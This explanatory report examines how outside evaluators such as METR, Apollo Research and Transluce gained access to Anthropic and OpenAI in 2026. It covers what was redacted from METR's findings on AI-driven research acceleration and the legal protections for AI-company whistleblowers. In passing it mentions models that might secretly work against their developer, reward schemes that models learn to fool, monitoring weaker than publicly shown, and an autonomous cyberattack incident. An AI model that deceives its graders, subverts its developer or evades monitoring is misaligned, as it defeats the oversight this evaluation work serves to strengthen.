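METR tried an intermediate arrangement in February and March 2026, before anyone had promised employee-level access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence about how well each company could control its AI agents. METR wanted to know what harm agents could do inside a company, why they might do it and whether they would have the opportunity.

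METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company could then decide which non-public evidence METR could include in the public report, but it had no editorial control. So a company could remove the evidence for a criticism, but not the criticism itself. This protects METR's conclusions better than letting the company approve the whole text would, although readers can hardly assess a conclusion when its evidence is missing.

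Under this arrangement, non-public evidence stayed private unless the company agreed to release it. The private report presumably also let each company correct mistakes before publication, which is useful as long as the company does not start bargaining over the conclusions.

A company could also leave the pilot without METR naming it. This made joining less risky, which mattered because METR could not compel anyone to take part. But it also let a company leave after seeing an unfavourable private report, without the public knowing it had ever taken part. The four companies may therefore not be typical of the industry.

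### The autumn pledges and the dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much larger promise in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that each frontier company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

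Both companies also promised freedom to publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

The companies made a weaker commitment to the government. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could meet this pledge, as described, by hiring a firm to test a finished model.

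The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, responded to the pledges with a letter that set conditions for embedded work. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, backed the letter. The headline of The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) sums up the demand. The Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. Evaluators can use it to tell readers what terms they worked under, which makes bad terms easier to spot even when evaluators have to accept them.

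The companies became more cautious once negotiations began. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

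The fear that evaluators will carry secrets between companies is reasonable, because they cannot forget training methods they have read. But California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and researchers already move between AI companies often. Half a dozen evaluators under confidentiality agreements probably add little to that risk. Having someone from management watch the evaluators would also do harm, because engineers are less likely to admit a problem in front of management. Separate teams for each company, with a waiting period before anyone switches, would address the same fear with less harm.

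A harder problem is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, as another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. Reinforcement learning is probably the clearest example. A company's reward scheme is one of its most valuable methods, and it also helps explain whether the model has learned to do good work or to fool its graders. An evaluator who must leave out the reward scheme may be unable to show why the model misbehaves.

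*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

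Anthropic's reason for checking newcomers' reports has some merit, since an evaluator that misunderstands a system could publish something badly wrong. That risk would justify a right to correct errors. A right to sign off goes further, because a company can use it to hold back an accurate report.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. OpenAI followed on November 16, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models scheme against their developers) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside models).

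| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Models' internal workings | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, with raw reasoning; selected tests and safety case documents |
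| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors should follow | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks |
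| Payment | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | Unclear | Any non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues | Publishable only if OpenAI attests or Apollo confirms the point independently | Under OpenAI's attestation protocol | Under OpenAI's attestation protocol | Under OpenAI's attestation protocol |
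| Right to say that something is missing | Yes, and to say whether the cut was justified | Yes, with the effect on its conclusions | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if the cuts affected its conclusions |

On paper, METR's terms with Anthropic are the most generous. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can remove. Publication is the default, with redaction as the exception, which reverses the terms of METR's pilot.

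Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explained that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Either the narrow categories did not apply to that project or they are wider than they sound. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had kept the right to mention them, and METR found some of them hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

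OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more access as they work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is a useful safeguard because a list of refused requests lets readers see where the evaluator could not look, while revealing almost nothing to a competitor.

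The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Transluce can study at least one such model, but its public report will cover only released ones. California's and New York's laws don't require a public report on a model that only the company uses, so the public may learn nothing about it from Transluce or from legally required reports. OpenAI has a plausible commercial reason for the ban, since rivals would learn from the results what it is about to release. Delaying publication until release would protect that interest, but the public would still get no results about a model that OpenAI never releases.

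Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. This lets Transluce appeal to someone above the managers whose work it is judging. But the committee is still part of OpenAI and can't substitute for a regulator or the public.

Apollo Research cannot publish what an OpenAI employee says in an interview, such as that a monitor failed for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that allow Apollo to disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule guards against rumour and honest mistakes. It also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence most likely to expose a problem that the records missed, and employees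 may say less if they know that the company will have to confirm their remarks.

OpenAI gives evaluators some freedom within these limits. METR can set its own priorities for the training run it is studying and design its own experiments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four fairly precise questions, including whether training rewards subversion and whether subversion occurs during internal use. Precise questions have an advantage over a general invitation to look around because it would be easy to notice if OpenAI refused to provide evidence on one of them.

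### Does OpenAI's offer meet its pledge?

Mowshowitz does not think selected access for a limited period is the employee-level access that Altman promised, though he praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to give them access. Some former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says they carry out its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, which shows how much easier the Accord is to satisfy than the pledge. OpenAI also points out that assessors will use some of the same resources as its researchers, such as source code, training data and conversations with engineers. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

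The critics are right about the wording of the pledge, since Transluce itself says it does not have employee-level access. The 2027 assessment will be better evidence of whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge than anything available now. Starting small is a sensible way to test security arrangements, provided they then grow.

*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026) reported that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot. Researchers from a group called Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report should count as a failure to show that the models are safe, and OpenAI should not be able to cite it as a clean result.

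### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the evaluator

In all of these arrangements, the company picks its evaluator. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who come inside, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate grounds, but a company could use the same power to keep out its most awkward critics, and a rejected candidate would have trouble proving it.

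Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the officials whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks, but bank examiners have far more power. They can demand records by law, the bank cannot send them away, and their agencies can order it to change its behaviour. METR does have more freedom to inform the public, because bank regulators keep most examination findings confidential.

Even bank examiners can grow too close to the people they watch. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that the New York Fed's staff deferred too much to banks. One person told the reviewers that regulatory capture had set in within three weeks on the job.

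Gyges argues that METR is too close to AI companies from the start. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors. He also considers it too small for the task, and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

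Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money and people into AI safety. Some people fear that METR will be too gentle with Anthropic, and others fear that evaluators exaggerate the dangers. Both groups are partly objecting to the fact that a small community supplies many of the experts at the AI companies and the evaluators.

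Social ties are a good reason to have more than one evaluator, from different backgrounds. They do not show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and METR has published criticism of Anthropic. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and Accenture, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face in October.

But evaluators from outside that community can have commercial conflicts. Accenture is a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI, so it benefits when customers trust the models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Goodfire may have a similar conflict. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contracting. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for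 more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but also that OpenAI sees it as a potential supplier.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it assesses and should not depend on it financially. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless pays Accenture, though it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Refusing payment, as Transluce does, avoids the most obvious conflict but leaves evaluators dependent on donors, and donations may not pay for enough staff to examine several companies year-round.

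Working for several companies makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them and lets it compare their practices. An evaluator limited to one client could not risk annoying it. Fear of leaks has not led to a ban on whole organisations working for more than one company, since METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's protocol addresses the risk of leaks through conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

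Financial auditing offers a partial solution. After the Enron scandal, Congress made board committees, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditors of listed companies, and in 2002 set up a body to inspect audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Without waiting for a law, OpenAI could copy the first reform by letting its Safety and Security Committee choose and dismiss evaluators.

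The present system's greatest weakness is that companies can dismiss their evaluators. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but the developer will still hire the auditor. Elsewhere in the United States, a company could decline to renew an agreement after a harsh report and blame the budget or security. An evaluator that expects this has a reason to soften its findings even before any redactions are made. Companies could at least promise to announce when an assessment ends early and to let the evaluator publish its own explanation. Neither would require them to reveal trade secrets.

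## METR's 2026 assessments of Anthropic: what was found and what was redacted

METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is probably the deepest look inside an AI company's research that any outside group has made public. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI itself. If a company uses its models to build better ones, each generation could speed up work on the next, a loop usually called recursive self-improvement. People would then have less time to notice and fix problems.

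The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. The team also examined Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

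Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and did not ask to. The study therefore depends on numbers that Anthropic supplied, though METR could look for inconsistencies in them and question the people who understood them.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It said the uncertainty was high and that it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work, such as choosing a research direction, may be slower.

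The main published evidence comes from benchmarks. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because a model that scores 95% has almost no room to improve. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch assigns each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score as 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. It chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. A model ranks higher if it does well on hard benchmarks, and the index can compare two models that took different tests as long as other models' scores link those tests. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

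METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

The result depends heavily on the earlier rate. If the index had been rising by thirteen points a year rather than ten, the same nineteen points would be an acceleration by a factor of only about 1.5. METR acknowledged that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the acceleration look too large. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. It said the gap might be due to that understatement, or to Anthropic tuning its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

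The confidence interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty, because it covers only the noise in the data under one method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The benchmark results are therefore fairly good evidence of some acceleration, but much weaker evidence that the speed has doubled.

Inside access affected this estimate. Mowshowitz reproduces a chart that includes internal models and thinks it rules out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue for that possibility. He estimates that the newest models raised the figure from about 1.7, in the documentation for a Claude Haiku model, to 1.9. METR could date unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees,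 which outsiders would not otherwise know.

METR's estimate of AI's contribution is weaker. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but not other causes such as better ideas from human researchers or better data. It thought that something other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. To judge whether AI was the main cause, readers need to know more about how Anthropic's research works, and the redactions matter most here.

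### What Anthropic removed

The redactions removed most of the key evidence but left METR's main conclusions about risk intact. Anthropic's stated purpose was to keep back confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that this table and remarks in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The comparison below draws on METR's published statements and on accounts of the report.

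| What METR examined | What METR could tell the public |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for internal models | An estimate of growth that includes these models |
| Training compute | Growth in compute does not explain the acceleration |
| Possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of compute or data | METR found none that was holding Anthropic back; Anthropic redacted the analysis |
| Interviews with researchers | AI can't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers see "signs of life" |
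| Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up from AI | AI probably causes most of the acceleration |

The missing analysis of bottlenecks is probably the most serious loss. Continued acceleration depends on whether something else starts to limit progress once AI does more of the work. For instance, if researchers have to wait for computing power to run experiments, faster coding will help less and less. METR found no such limit, which is one of its most worrying conclusions, and readers have to accept it without seeing the reasoning.

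Anthropic has a real commercial reason for withholding that analysis, which would show rivals which constraints Anthropic had overcome and where to spend their own money. Slowing rivals down may also have a safety benefit. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, called the removed information "highly commercially sensitive" in a letter to a British parliamentary committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. The letter did not mention theft or misuse.

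White sent that letter on December 4, the same day that Anthropic published its loss curve and an upper limit on the compute behind most of its 2026 models. METR had also seen pretraining metrics and compute data. Outsiders can't tell whether the newly published figures were among those Anthropic had removed a month earlier. If they were, keeping them secret had very little value by December. Otherwise, the company had found that it could publish some sensitive training data without revealing what it most wanted to protect.

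METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure about it. METR's team also disagreed internally. The redacted evidence may therefore contain reasons for doubt as well as reasons for alarm. Mowshowitz thinks it strengthens METR's case, and reads the benchmark analysis as the part of the argument that METR was allowed to show. That reading may be right, but it is less cautious than METR's own account.

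METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out of its pilot with four companies, had smaller gaps. It stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The pilot was about controlling AI agents, whereas a study of acceleration needs figures on how a company trains better models, which are much closer to its algorithmic secrets.

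### The August risk report in public and in private

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models under its safety framework. The second, published on August 14, has 186 pages and covers February to July 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version discloses some embarrassing facts, such as a gap in one of Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse that the company didn't notice for eleven months. METR also read a private version, so it could compare what Anthropic believed with what it told the public.

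| | Statement about the speed-up from AI |
|---|---|
| Public report | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private report | The central estimate is just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from a leading indicator in the private report | 1.97 |

The public sentence matches Anthropic's central estimate, so it is hard to call it false. But it stated flatly that the factor was below two, when the private estimate was uncertain and close to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Unlike a visible redaction, the public sentence gave readers no reason to suspect that the private version was less certain.

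METR's doubled growth rate does not by itself refute the August statement, because the two figures make different comparisons. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress in 2024 and 2025. The August report, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes it, compared the pace of research with what it would be without AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would be multiplying it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. That multiplier would be somewhat higher if AI was already helping in the earlier period. The private report itself gives METR better evidence against the August wording.

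The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework has an early warning threshold for the automation of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also dated November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to the threshold among the changes since the previous report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, went further. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, she concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

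METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on this subject in May, when it found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people estimate such effects. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Counting redactions can mislead, because a report may also rely on evidence that was never published. In an updated version of the review, METR noted that the February report had no specific redactions for it to comment on, yet depended substantially on such evidence.

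On October 20, METR reviewed another part of the August report, on whether Anthropic's models might work against the company in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

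Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This omission is more troubling than the missing material on acceleration. There may be a good security reason to keep the details private, at least until Anthropic fixes the weakness, but the public saw a more reassuring selection of evidence than the evaluators did. Anthropic could have disclosed that it had left out some failures, and roughly how serious they were, without explaining how to repeat them.

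The terms of that review were stricter on paper than the terms in November. METR worked only from the internal risk report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, although the review was critical, and the changes METR made after Anthropic's comments did not alter the conclusions. Two weeks later, under an arrangement that gave METR much deeper access, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. The subject matter probably explains the difference, because criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is embarrassing but doesn't help a rival train a better model.

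In both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating. The reasons for the ratings are much more informative than the ratings themselves, because a risk that is low mainly due to the models' limited capabilities will rise as the models improve.

### Should the public get the evidence or only the verdict?

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published six weeks before the acceleration study, argued that the public needs more than evaluators' judgements. Cotra says there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about the problem are too vague to verify or disprove. She concludes that evaluators should focus less on auditing those claims and more on producing evidence, by forming and testing hypotheses, and should publish as much of that evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have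 to trust evaluators not to lie, but would no longer have to trust them to interpret difficult evidence correctly.

Cotra expects both companies and the public to benefit. Competitors find it hard, legally and socially, to share safety methods in private, so they learn about each other's work mostly from publications, which usually lack the detail needed to copy a method. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from faster AI development than company employees do, could join the debate about safety standards. Published evidence would also show which evaluators do careful work, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and that METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack left out its prompts and code.

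Anthropic argued the opposite when it announced its agreement with METR in October. It wrote that it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. It would therefore give evaluators deep access and let them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. The public would rely on evaluators who understand Anthropic's systems nearly as well as the company does.

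This substitution works best for simple facts. If the question is whether a monitor was running on a certain day, a trusted evaluator can check the records and report the answer, and the public loses little by not seeing them. It works badly when competent people can disagree about the same evidence, which is how METR described much of the redacted material on acceleration. Additional readers would have been most useful for that material. The November report also disclosed much less of the "evidence" Anthropic had mentioned than of the conclusions.

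Cotra's argument also has a gap, because her main examples of what companies should learn from each other are alignment training and monitoring, where copying makes everyone safer. If Anthropic published everything METR saw about acceleration, competitors could also copy whatever made its research faster. Much of the evidence that would make this disclosure useful would also make it risky. Full publication therefore seems right for most evidence about safeguards once flaws are fixed, but much harder to justify for training metrics.

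Anthropic could show the rest to more people without publishing it. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked the company on November 27 for the full report or an explanation of each redaction. In a letter of December 4, White provided neither, instead giving one reason for all the redactions. White conceded that they make it hard for others to verify METR's work, "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

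Byrne's second request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic has given. Rivals can't learn anything from a document that stays inside a committee, so the company would have to argue that the committee might leak it. The committee could ask independent scientists to interpret training metrics under the same confidentiality, since Members of Parliament may not be the best people to do so.

### What readers can check for themselves

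Readers can check the benchmark analysis of released models, because others can run those models on the same tests. They can also see how much the estimate changes when METR varies its assumptions. They have to trust Anthropic's scores for internal models and METR's judgement on the role of AI and the lack of bottlenecks. They also cannot tell whether each redaction was necessary.

METR's conclusions have some indirect support. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If evaluators changed their minds after seeing the private data, the data were probably persuasive, but the evaluators could still have misread them.

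White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with the conclusions, but its agreement is weaker support than it seems because the company may benefit from the finding. Chan and Huamani note that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and investors may well like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. The finding is, however, awkward for Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for slower progress in September.

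If Anthropic later releases some of the models that METR included, or their successors, outsiders can measure their abilities and better test whether the trend holds. That test will come too late to inform any decision about whether the company should slow down in the autumn of 2026, and it will not cover models that stay internal.

A second study at another company would help sooner. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining acceleration at other developers, along with their internal incidents and whether their AI agents could get away with serious harm. If OpenAI's figures showed a similar speed-up, the result at Anthropic would be less likely to have come from a quirk in one company's benchmarks. The companies could also agree in advance on a few figures that each would let METR publish, so that none disclosed more than its rivals.

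## Employees who report safety concerns

METR's reviews of Anthropic relied on records the company supplied and on interviews with staff. Employees also know things that leave no record, such as a test a manager called off or a worry a whole team shares. They can often tell when a published summary is accurate but misleading. If OpenAI had not disclosed the July 19 incident on its own computers, officials could have learned of it only from an employee.

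Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote the transparency proposals of October 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of very capable AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

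### What keeps staff quiet

AI companies have employees sign confidentiality agreements that cover most of what they learn at work. An employee who breaks one risks dismissal and a lawsuit. A court can add a penalty of up to twice the damages if the information is a trade secret and the employee acted wilfully and maliciously. Most of the publicly known suits are against people accused of taking files to a rival, such as a former engineer xAI sued in August 2025. No AI company seems to have sued anyone over a safety warning, but the possibility of a suit can deter someone who would have to pay for a lawyer.

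Employees also hold much of their wealth in company shares. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After journalists exposed the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back earned shares and released most former employees from the promise.

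In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop banning criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked them not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

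In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had sent a safety document to three outside researchers for comment, after removing the sensitive parts. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns later in 2024, and California then gave some employees legal protection. Neither change gave staff a general right to go public, and dismissal remains a strong deterrent.

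In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. Outsiders can't rule out the company's account either, since someone who raises a valid concern may also have broken a rule.

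### Which warnings the law protects

Four sets of rules matter most for AI staff, and one of them is still only a bill.

| Rules | What an employee can report | To whom | Press or outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act | A suspected violation of law | Officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal | No |
| California's SB 53 | A violation of SB 53; for some staff, a catastrophic danger | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, colleagues who can investigate | No |
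| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The employer or the authorities | The press in some cases; evaluators unclear |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | A violation of federal law, weak security, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, colleagues who can act | No |

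Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, employees and contractors are immune from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employer that doesn't mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements can't recover exemplary damages or legal fees if it sues the employee under the Act.

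This immunity has large gaps. It does not prevent an employer from firing the employee or excuse breaking into files, and it may not defeat a claim for breach of contract. The employee may also have to go through part of a lawsuit before benefiting from it. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's claim against an employee who had given documents to his lawyer, because the employee had not yet shown what he planned to do with them.

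The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but do not have to be right. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation, such as a false statement in a safety framework.

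A covered employee who challenges a punishment must first show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case is pending and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees out of reporting.

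The whistleblower rules also cover more models than SB 53's publication duties do. They apply to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, not only to those trained with more than 10^26 operations. An Anthropic employee could therefore report a catastrophic danger from a Claude model that is too small to require a transparency report.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several weaknesses in the California law. It is unclear how many employees are "covered", since the term could include everyone in information security or only part of the safety team. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, although companies often use contractors to test models. The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, so a company has more to fear from a lawsuit by the employee. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*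 that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

### Dangers that break no law

SB 53 protects employees who report some conduct that is dangerous but not illegal, but its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, is very high. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, nor would a cyberattack directed by a person, whatever its size. Employees would have to estimate the harm from a new technology before they knew whether the law protected them.

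Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. SB 53 covers autonomous cyberattacks, but this one injured nobody and is not known to have cost anything near $1 billion. An employee who predicted it accurately might therefore have had no protection, even though the law would have protected someone who reasonably feared a much worse attack.

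Other laws set a lower threshold. New York's general whistleblower law covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 1999, British law has protected workers who report a danger to any individual's health or safety, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London.

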